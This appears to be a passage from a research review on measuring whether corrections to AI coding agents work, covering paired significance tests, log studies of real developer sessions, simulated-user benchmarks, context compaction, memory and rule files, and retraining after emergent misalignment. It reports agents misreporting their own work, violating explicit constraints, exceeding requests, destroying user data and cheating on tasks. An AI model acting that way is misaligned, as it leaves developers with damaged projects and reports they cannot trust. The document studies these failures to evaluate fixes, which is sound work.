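Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. The evaluator should change only that part of the history, restore the run and execute the rest instead of predicting it. The report should include a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. To obtain it, the evaluator also restores the run without changing anything and compares the result with the live run. The evaluator should decide beforehand how much agreement is enough.

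How closely restored runs must match live ones depends on the claim. To show that a correction would have rescued one particular run, the restored run must match it exactly, including its random events. To show that the correction raises the average success rate, restored and live runs only need to succeed about equally often over many repeats. This weaker requirement is useful because exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers.

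According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, several methods already execute changed runs, including DoVer and CausalFlow, which does so where it can, but none of the methods they examined reports a measured certificate. They have not yet applied the full standard themselves. ReplayRCA, which they do not discuss, comes close on one point because it repeats every recorded action before a change and checks that each observation is identical to the recorded one. Its simulated shop also has no random events that a snapshot could miss.

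### Significance tests and a worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a guardrail's feedback on 50 tasks. The evaluator runs each task twice from the same restored state, once with the feedback and once with a placebo message.

| | Corrected run succeeds | Corrected run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Placebo run succeeds** | 21 | 4 |
| **Placebo run fails** | 11 | 14 |

The success rate rises from 50 to 64 per cent. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this gain. It leaves out the 35 tasks whose result did not change. If the feedback had no effect, each of the other 15 would be as likely to be a disruption as a recovery, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 per cent of the time (p = 0.12). Most researchers require less than 5 per cent, so this result is encouraging but weak.

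An interval gives a better idea of what the effect might be. Write b for the recoveries, c for the disruptions and n for the number of tasks. The standard error of the gain is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(15 − 49/50) / 50 = 0.075

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −1 to +29 points, so the feedback may have had no benefit or a very large one. If the evaluator had treated the two sets of runs as separate samples instead of pairs, the interval would have been wider, from −5 to +33 points.

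The same gain can be stronger evidence if fewer tasks change. With 7 recoveries and no disruptions, the gain is still 14 points, but p falls to 0.016. An evaluator would need about 120 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain from a correction that recovers 22 per cent of tasks and disrupts 8 per cent, as in the table.

McNemar's test can also compare two methods of repair. Luan and colleagues used it to compare the critic and self-reflection with plain reruns in each of the three systems, and found no significant difference. However, adding up their counts across the systems shows that the critic repaired 13 failures that plain reruns did not, while plain reruns repaired 30 that the critic did not (p = 0.014). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same tasks appear in more than one system and nobody planned the comparison in advance. Even so, the critic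 is unlikely to have been better than a plain rerun.

#### Repeated runs and more tasks

Running each task several times in each condition reduces the noise from single runs. The evaluator can then calculate the difference in success rates for each task and average those differences. The confidence interval for this average should be calculated with the task as the unit, for example by drawing many random samples of tasks and seeing how much the average varies. Five runs on each of 50 tasks are not 250 independent results, because the agent will fail an impossible task all five times. Treating the runs as independent will usually make the interval too narrow.

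Running more continuations can't make up for a small set of tasks. When Canale and Soulis recalculated their scores with one continuation instead of five, the scores changed by only 3.2 points on average. Their intervals still extended about 10 points on either side, because the effect varied so much between the 62 failures. They estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two of the better models would require about 84 failures, and a 5-point difference about 337.

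#### Rare outcomes and many comparisons

The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval is unreliable when counts are small. For DeAction's result of one successful attack in 50 tasks, it gives a range from about −2 to +6 per cent, although a success rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval, which Luan and colleagues use for their repair rates, always stays between 0 and 100 per cent. Here it runs from about 0.4 to 10 per cent, so the true rate of successful attacks might be as high as one in ten.

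Testing many corrections at once also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. Comparing 13 models in pairs requires 78 tests, and even if all the models were equally good, we would expect about four of those tests to be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Canale and Soulis applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests, and none of their 78 differences remained significant. An evaluator who tries ten versions of a warning and reports the best one has the same problem, and should test that version again on new tasks.

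## What logs of real coding sessions show

Most experiments described so far use benchmark tasks, because an evaluator can run the same task with and without a correction. Logs of real coding sessions contain work developers cared about and corrections they chose to make. They can show what developers complain about, how often, and sometimes what the agent did next. But each session happened only once, so a log can't show how it would have ended without the correction.

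### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers used an agent inside a code editor in nearly 60 per cent of the sessions and a command-line agent such as Claude Code in the rest. They counted a misalignment only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

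GPT-5.4 read each whole session and recorded every such episode, with quotations as evidence. Many of the 29,896 records were wrong. In some, GPT-5.4 faulted the agent for things the developer hadn't minded, and in others for skipping an action that the agent may have taken without the log showing it. Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 check each record against its evidence, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 per cent genuine. On 30 sessions, annotators rated the completeness of the records at 1.77 out of 2, so the method seems to miss few visible complaints.

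GPT-5.4 also labelled the form, cause, consequences and resolution of each episode. On average, 82 per cent of its labels matched those agreed by two experts. The table shows the seven forms. An episode can have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
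| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Added infinite scrolling when asked for pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete just before it crashed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test with the wrong expected answer |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed a build failure on an outdated cache |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed a slide's format when asked to explain it |
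| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Used syntax that the command line didn't accept |

This idea of misalignment is broader than Ning and colleagues' definition, which would exclude much of the faulty code and many of the faulty commands as honest attempts. It is also narrower in one way, because it only counts mistakes that someone complained about.

### What the mistakes cost, and who fixed them

In 90.50 per cent of the episodes, the mistake did no material damage to the project, but it reduced the developer's trust and meant they had to explain the request again or recheck the agent's claims. Another 8.44 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07 per cent) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, the agent was supposed to help set up logins without passwords. According to the developer, its changes destroyed existing user data, and its next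 plan would have deleted the user database again.

The figure of 90.50 per cent is approximate. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity label in only 64 of 100 cases, and the experts had initially agreed with each other on 71. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, one of the main disagreements between the models was over whether an episode had caused no damage or easily reversible damage. The finding that hard-to-reverse damage is rare is more reliable, because both models put it below 2 per cent. The low level of damage is also partly due to the developers, who may have stopped some mistakes before they did harm. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as developers delegate longer tasks and watch less closely.

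The figures on repairs need even more care, because only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33 per cent, ended with a visible resolution. In 1,376 of these (91.49 per cent), the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 83, and the agent corrected itself in 45. For the other 90.67 per cent of episodes, the log doesn't show whether anybody fixed the problem, and developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

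The sample leaves out mistakes that agents notice before the developer objects, so it understates how often agents correct themselves. Duan and colleagues, whose sample didn't depend on complaints, found that agents resolved about half of their errors unaided. Most failed corrections are hidden among the episodes with no visible resolution, so the 91.49 per cent isn't a success rate for corrections. The share of all episodes in which an objection led to a repair could be anywhere between 9 and 99 per cent.

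### Recurrence and change over time

A session contained a misalignment 51.9 per cent of the time when the previous session in the same repository had one, and 33.6 per cent of the time when it did not. The same types of mistake also tended to return. Among pairs of adjacent sessions that both had problems, a faulty command was 4.1 times as likely as usual in the second session if there was one in the first.

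This could mean that corrections don't carry over to the next session, or it could reflect what adjacent sessions have in common. They usually share a codebase and often a developer, and some codebases are difficult and some developers complain a lot. A developer on Windows might see the same incompatible command in every session just because of the operating system. To find out whether a correction made a mistake less likely to recur, we would need to compare it with similar mistakes that nobody corrected. The study includes only mistakes that somebody objected to, so answering the question requires controlled tests of whether corrections persist.

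Between February 2025 and April 2026, the fitted trend fell by roughly 12 episodes per 100 user messages. Part of this drop may reflect a move from agents in editors, which had 13.2 episodes per 100 messages, to command-line agents, which had 5.1. Even a complete switch would account for only about 8 of the 12, so the change in tools is probably not the whole explanation.

The mix of complaints also changed. Misdiagnoses, overreach and faulty code became a smaller share of the episodes, while constraint violations and misreported work became a larger share. Faulty commands showed no clear overall trend. A type of complaint can become rarer even as its share grows. For example, if episodes fall from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and constraint violations fall from 3 to 2, the share of constraint violations rises from 30 to 40 per cent.

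Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests more than it rewards obeying constraints or reporting honestly. That seems plausible, but developers may also have started giving their agents more rules, which would give the agents more chances to break one.

### Pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing collection of sessions from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the results. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories and more than 229,000 user messages. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of the sessions in their own study from an earlier version, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

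A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labels each user message using the conversation before it. A *correction* supplies missing information or redirects the agent, a *rejection* refuses or reverts its work, and a *failure report* says that the result is broken. These three count as pushback, and a fourth label covers everything else. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7 per cent of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent, so one or the other happened in about half of all turns. Tang and colleagues quote a pushback rate of 41 per cent from the earlier version.

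The SWE-chat pushback rate is about eight times the 5.1 episodes per 100 messages that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, even though most of those sessions came from SWE-chat. One episode can include several complaints, and Tang and colleagues dropped cases with weak evidence. The SWE-chat classifier also counts a change of mind as a correction, so a user who asks for tests and later decides to skip them is counted as pushing back, even though the agent did nothing wrong. A pushback rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted.

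When it only had to separate pushback from everything else, the classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of 100 messages. If all 21 errors went in the same direction, the true rate of pushback could be about 21 points higher or lower than measured. Two people independently labelled messages and agreed on 94 per cent of them, so the distinction itself is fairly clear. A stronger model did slightly better, but Baumann and colleagues chose the cheaper one because each label requires reading a long transcript.

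Baumann and colleagues also replayed every edit in SWE-chat to measure how much of the agents' code developers keep. They found that 59.4 per cent of the lines agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Developers deleted about 30 per cent, and agents overwrote about 8 per cent themselves. In the first release, in April 2026, only 44.3 per cent of agents' lines ended up in a commit. Agents may have improved since then, but the two figures describe different groups of users and agents, because the number of repositories had more than tripled and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85 to 69 per cent.

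Code survival is a poor measure of whether corrections work. Suppose a developer rejects 50 lines, the agent replaces them with 50 good ones, and the developer commits those. The correction worked perfectly, but only 50 of the agent's 100 lines survived. If the developer had accepted the bad lines without reading them, all of the agent's code would have survived.

### What logs can and cannot measure

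When a developer tells an agent to stop editing the test files, a log can show whether the agent leaves them alone in its next turn, whether the developer has to repeat the complaint later, and how many turns pass before the problem is fixed. Sometimes the outcome is obvious, as in one SWE-chat session where the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting even though the user had corrected it more than once.

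The opposite case, in which the developer never mentions the test files again, is harder to interpret. The agent may have complied, but the developer may also have restored the files by hand, given up, or failed to notice the next edit. Sessions whose output the user abandons may never reach the public logs, so SWE-chat probably misses some of the worst cases. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 58.6 if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20 per cent of all sessions and each scored zero.

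#### Harder tasks draw more corrections

Comparing corrected sessions with uncorrected ones doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a correction raises the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent on hard tasks and from 90 to 95 per cent on easy ones. Hard tasks go wrong more often, so 80 of 100 corrected sessions involve hard tasks, compared with 20 of 100 uncorrected sessions. Corrected sessions would then succeed 59 per cent of the time and uncorrected ones 78 per cent, even though corrections help on both kinds of task.

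| | Hard tasks that succeed | Easy tasks that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 corrected sessions | 40 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 59% |
| 100 uncorrected sessions | 6 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 78% |

Corrections help with both kinds of task, yet the corrected sessions look 19 points worse than the uncorrected ones. An evaluator could limit the comparison to tasks of similar difficulty, but a log rarely shows how difficult a task was before the agent attempted it. Meta could switch Wink off for half of its traffic, but an evaluator can't switch off users' own complaints.

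#### Better agents or less attentive users

Leaving aside changes of mind, the pushback rate is roughly

pushback rate = share of turns with a mistake × share of mistakes that users notice and mention

Suppose that agents make a mistake in 20 per cent of turns and users object to 80 per cent of the mistakes, so the pushback rate is 16 per cent. A year later, the rate has dropped to 8 per cent. The log would look the same whether agents now made mistakes in only 10 per cent of turns, or made as many as before and users objected to only 40 per cent of them.

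In SWE-chat, developers kept 65.0 per cent of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, compared with 55.9 per cent when they shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. SWE-chat says that the higher survival could reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The security figures give some reason to take the second explanation seriously, but they don't settle the question, because the two groups may have worked on different kinds of project. The share of sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything rose from under 20 per cent in February 2026 to over 50 per cent in recent months, while pushback stayed roughly stable. The number of mistakes agents made and the share that users objected to may both have changed little, or one may have risen while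 the other fell.

People could separate the two explanations by checking random samples of turns that drew no complaint, from the start and end of the period. If the share with overlooked mistakes hasn't risen, a fall in pushback is good evidence that agents have improved. The result would still apply only to users like those in the logs. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) finds that public collections of sessions do not represent one another, and about 16 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

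### Recreating sessions under controlled conditions

A simulated user lets researchers repeat a session. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the user reveals the requirements bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), the user adds details, revises them and switches tasks. In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the user edits the code while the agent is working on it. All three teams tested GPT 5.5, which now has successors, on the same coding tasks with and without these complications.

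| Study | What the user does | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Reveals requirements gradually | 75 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Tack and colleagues | Adds and changes requirements | 50 | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Inserts conflicting code | 200 | 80.5% | 79.2% |

The drops measure how much worse the agent does when it has to work out the request from a conversation or cope with a user's interference. They do not mean that corrections are harmful, because the agent working alone gets the complete request at the start.

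#### Requirements that arrive one at a time

The simulated user in SWE-INTERACT starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files after each message, and then criticises the work or adds a requirement. It imitates the terse, demanding developers who are common in SWE-chat. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 50.7 to 26.7 per cent, and GPT 5.5's fell by about as much. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 21.3 to 18.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 75 tasks.

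Feedback helped agents address more of the user's goals. By the end, the three models just mentioned had addressed over 90 per cent of the goals on average, according to an LLM judge. Yet they solved at most 27 per cent of the tasks, so code can appear to follow every correction and still fail the tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 classify the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, another third were for requirements the agent had forgotten, and about 12 per cent were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a flaw in the benchmark.

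The type of user also matters. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7 per cent of the tasks with the demanding user and 29.3 per cent with a more neutral one who simply gave requirements when asked. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) adds simulated users in several roles to existing coding benchmarks so that evaluators can study such differences.

#### A user who changes the request

Tack and colleagues wanted to score agents on requests that change during a conversation, without relying on an LLM judge. They take an existing task with a known answer and make it the user's final request. A language model then writes the conversation that leads up to it. If the original task is to find a restaurant in Brooklyn, the user might first ask for one in New York and correct this later. Because the final request matches the original task, the task's existing tests can score the agent's final answer.

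The main experiment by Tack and colleagues made six changes per conversation: two added details, two revisions and two switches from a related task. On school mathematics problems, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent, but on the coding tasks it solved only three fewer out of 50. Three of the nine models solved none of the coding tasks, including Grok 4.20, which had solved 84 per cent without the changes. But Tack and colleagues report that several agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They had doubled the limit for two models that often reached it, and one of those, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 76 per cent both with and without the changes. The zeros may therefore reflect the limit more than any failure to understand the user.

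Because the user's changes follow a script whatever the agent does, the test measures whether an agent can keep up with a changing request, not whether it repairs its own mistakes after a complaint. The test also scores only the end of the conversation, so an agent can ignore a revision for several turns and still pass. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests all the active requirements after each round and records when one first breaks, which would catch a correction that fixes one thing and undoes another.

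#### A user who is wrong

In SWE-Touch, the simulated user makes a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the task. The edits average seven lines, and Tan and colleagues checked that the tests would still fail with the correct repair applied on top of the edit. The edit appears with a message from the user when the agent reaches the relevant code, and this can happen up to three times per run.

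Success fell by an average of 7.7 points across nine models, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agents had kept the conflicting code in 63.3 per cent of the failed runs. Claude Opus 4.8 still solved 96.0 per cent of the tasks it had solved in most of its runs without the edit, but Qwen3-Coder-480B solved only 60.8 per cent of its own. The tasks that a model no longer solved count as disruptions, although some would occur by chance in any second set of runs. The main comparison doesn't include a harmless edit with a similar message, so part of the loss could come from the interruption itself.

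Measuring compliance is not enough, because an evaluator who checked only whether agents accept users' changes to the code would give full marks to many of the failed runs. However, the benchmark assumes that the original request takes priority over the user's later edit. Real users may have changed their minds, and an agent that silently replaces their code may be misaligned, so asking the user would often be the best response.

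#### Counting corrections with a fixed user

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recreating the logs. Wu and colleagues turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks that other agents can repeat. After each agent turn, a simulated user decides whether to speak, based on what the original user wanted and what prompted that user to step in. An LLM judge scores the final code. The researchers also count corrections, weighting a hint of doubt one-fifth as much as an explicit correction.

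Claude Opus 4.8 completed 63 per cent of the tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per run, while MiniMax-2.7 completed 40 per cent and needed 2.17. Across all seven models, the correlation between success and the number of corrections was −0.92. Because the simulated user follows the same instructions with every agent, this comparison largely avoids the problem of users watching some agents less closely than others. The result supports using corrections to compare agents when the tasks and the user stay the same, which they don't in ordinary logs. However, the 109 tasks come from less than 1 per cent of the recorded sessions, and Wu and colleagues chose sessions with clear goals and testable results.

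The correlation doesn't show whether the corrections worked. A weak agent makes more mistakes and therefore draws more complaints, even if every complaint helps. To measure the effect, an evaluator could rerun the same tasks with a user who stays silent about mistakes. That user would still have to state new requirements. Otherwise the agent would fail for lack of information, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the failure to the missing corrections.

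## Whether a correction lasts and carries over to new tasks

A developer tells a coding agent to fix the code and leave the tests alone. The agent complies, but it may edit the tests again tomorrow. Evaluators couldn't determine from logs of real sessions whether corrections prevent such repeats, so they have to test corrected and uncorrected copies of an agent on new tasks.

### Five distances from the correction

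The new work can be close to the original task or far from it.

| When the evaluator tests the agent | Example | What could carry the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same session | The agent fixes another bug an hour later | The developer's message, still in the context |
| After the software shortens the context | The same, in a very long session | A summary of the conversation |
| In a new session | The agent resumes the project the next day | A memory or an instruction file |
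| On a new task of the same kind | The agent fixes a bug in another project | A rule that isn't tied to the first project |
| On a different kind of task | The agent reconciles accounts and must not alter the bank statement to make the totals match | A general habit of not tampering with checks |

Training can carry a correction to any of these distances, because it changes the model itself.

Each test also needs tasks to which the correction does not apply. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which describes a memory of tested corrections, gives an example. A user wants a list of people aged at least 18, the agent writes a database query for ages above 18, and the correction tells it to include 18. If the next user wants people strictly above 18, an agent that applies the correction again will get the query wrong when it would otherwise have got it right, and an evaluator who tests only "at least" queries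 will miss the error.

### Fading and forgetting within a session

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a coding agent's compliance with a standing instruction tended to fall as it wrote more code in a session. The instruction was deliberately trivial, so compliance with more demanding ones may fall faster or slower. A test immediately after a correction will probably overstate later compliance.

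Sometimes an agent seems to forget because the software never showed it the relevant text. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied small models that asked a question, received the answer and then asked again in 45 to 67 per cent of episodes. Both models they retested stopped doing this once the software included the agent's own earlier question in its context. An evaluator should check that the correction is still in the model's context before blaming the model.

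Instructions given early in a long session are often lost. When the context is nearly full, most coding agents replace the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild command-line programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message. Although the summarisation prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that has been left out can't be recovered.

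Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These averages cover all the summaries in a run, so a model that compacts its context more often may look worse partly for that reason.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat. They found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, 81 per cent of which survived in the next summary. Summaries dropped 6 per cent of the feature requirements, 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of the instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often work out a lost feature requirement from its own files, but it could not learn from them that the user wanted the tests left alone.

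The survival rate also depends on the setup. According to Salle and colleagues, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that only about 17 per cent of constraints, such as an instruction not to delete emails before the user confirms, survived compaction. That study mostly used open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting runs off at 100,000 tokens.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores barely changed with the frequency of compaction, so an evaluator who looked only at task success would have missed the lost rules. But a missing rule doesn't prove that the agent broke it. When agents cheated in the program-building tasks, they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have started the cheating. A good test records both whether the summary keeps the correction and whether the agent obeys it.

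### Memory in a new session

A simple way to test memory is to repeat the same request in a new session. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) repairs a faulty memory, loads it into a fresh agent and counts how many of the recovered cases fail again. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) uses coding tasks that the agent can complete only if it remembers an earlier session, because the information it needs is in neither the later prompt nor the files.

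*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on remembered corrections. It used 142 cases from one developer's coding sessions in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. The researchers turned some of these cases into 19 test tasks with 29 checks, removing the relevant preference from each prompt, and drew the memories and rules from the rest. The table shows average compliance for six models.

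| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria and a checker | 70.1% |

Agents failed 57.5 per cent of the checks with Mem0 and 68.4 per cent with no memory, so Mem0 reduced failures by about 11 percentage points. Even when given the relevant rules, the agents failed almost half of the checks. The exact percentages may not apply to other users, because all the cases come from one person and Zhou and colleagues chose preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble.

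The TellOnce system turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope. Where possible, it also writes a check, blocks actions that fail the check and asks the agent to revise its output. In the main experiment, simulated users corrected the agent on a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks from the same benchmark without further corrections. ClawArena tests agents with information that keeps changing, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning trips. PGMem is another memory system. The table's middle columns show the percentage of responses that violated at least one preference.

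| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce | Task score, no memory | Task score, TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
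| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 53.4 |

Corrections clearly carried over to new tasks of the same kind, and task scores stayed about the same. The gains may be smaller with real users, because many of their preferences match what an agent would do anyway. On ClawArena, agents without memory violated at least one preference in nearly every response, so the simulated users must have wanted things that agents hardly ever do by default.

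Some of the improvement comes from enforcement. For GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, giving the agent all the learned rules as text lowered violations from 99.8 to 54.6 per cent. Selecting only the relevant rules lowered them to 49.8 per cent, and adding checking and revising lowered them to 34.7 per cent. About 45 of the 65 points therefore came from the text of the rules, and 15 came from checking and revising, which is in effect a guardrail built from past corrections. A developer who switched off the checks would lose those 15 points. The comparison doesn't adjust for the different amounts of computation the methods used.

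Feedback on the quality of the work carried over less. After learning from 60 SWE-Together tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's first attempts at 49 new tasks scored 38.2 instead of 36.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 38.6 instead of 37.0. Sol's final scores rose by more, from 62.8 to 68.2, but they are a less clean test of memory than the first attempts because the simulated user had by then given new feedback on the current task.

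### Memories that do harm

A stored lesson can also make an agent fail tasks it used to complete. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent had learned from many episodes to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned 5 items per page by default. The agent mistook the first page for the last, so it missed the remaining results and failed a task it had completed without the memory. After the researchers reworded the lesson by hand, the agent's score on hard tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0. The system had counted how many episodes supported each lesson, but that count can be as high for a wrong lesson as for a right one.

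An agent's memory can also record corrections that nobody made. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two personal agents stored proposals in long-term memory when the user had never responded to them. The agents had recorded 86 to 100 per cent of these stored proposals as confirmed information.

Correcting a false claim in an agent's memory works better when the correction targets the stored notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied false claims that agents had accepted and saved. Two turns of explicit memory editing reduced later failures from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent in one agent and from 36.5 to 30.9 per cent in another. Retracting the claim in conversation helped less. About three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes after the editing, so an evaluator who only counted deleted notes would have missed much of the benefit.

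### Instruction files

Many developers write standing corrections into a file such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents load at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories that contained such files. The agents' success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' own file than with no file (p = 0.21), and 2 points lower with a file generated by a language model than with no file (p = 0.37). The generated files raised the cost by 23 per cent, and the developers' files added about three steps per task.

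The agents ran more tests and used the project's own tools more when they had a file than when they didn't, so they were not ignoring the files. A developer who writes "use our package manager" may be satisfied when the agent does so, even if no extra tests pass. Task success is therefore the wrong measure for this kind of correction, and compliance has to be measured separately.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar pattern in 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53.3 per cent of tasks without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one, while Codex solved 58.8 per cent without and 56.9 per cent with one. With at most 17 tasks, the study had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, so these results don't rule out a useful gain. In one project, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. As intended, Claude Code ran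 the full suite less often with the file, 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7. However, this finding rests on a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed it only afterwards.

If a new rule file improves results, an evaluator should also test a placebo file of the same length with unrelated rules, to see whether the content matters. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules that people had selected. The only rules that improved performance on their own were explicit prohibitions.

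Agents may also never read a rule if it is in a file that the software does not load automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with policies on AI-written contributions. The agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. A reminder or a quotation of the rule made three of the four more likely to disclose that an AI had written the code, with rates as high as 77 per cent. But no agent left a step to a human when the policy required it, even with the rule quoted, so it seems to be easier to get an agent to add a step than to leave one out. Each agent had only nine or ten valid runs, however, so the true rate at which any one agent leaves a required step to a human could still be as high as about 30 per cent.

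Programs outside the model can enforce some rules more reliably than prompts can. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with the checks and 67.0 per cent with the same rules in the prompt alone. The same paper cites an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 per cent of choices when the file lacked a one-sentence fix. A correction can therefore last too long, and a test of persistence should include a case where the user has withdrawn the correction.

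### Corrections made by training

A correction made through training doesn't depend on the agent keeping and retrieving a note, but the training can unintentionally change other behaviour, and later training can undo the correction.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately misaligned several models by fine-tuning them on narrow data such as risky financial advice, which also made them misbehave in unrelated situations. They then tried to repair the models with a second round of fine-tuning. In GPT-4.1, all four kinds of repair data reduced average misalignment on four tests from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. The repair data were correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions and an exercise in recognising the model's own summaries.

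If Tagade and colleagues had tested only the correct advice, they might naturally have credited its content for the result. Training on ordinary, unrelated data is therefore the right control for a correction made by training. With the other two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, correct advice generally did better than the alternatives, so its content did seem to matter there.

They also reversed the order and gave the benign training first, to see whether it would protect the model from the harmful data. Qwen ended up more misaligned after training on the risky financial advice if it had first been trained on correct advice than if it had no prior training, even though the same correct advice had been among the best repairs when it came second. So a developer can't tell from a test straight after the repair whether the repair will last through the next round of training.

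### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that correct ten kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and confident answers about things the model doesn't know. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour each time and saw the scores.

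#### Scores and side effects

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

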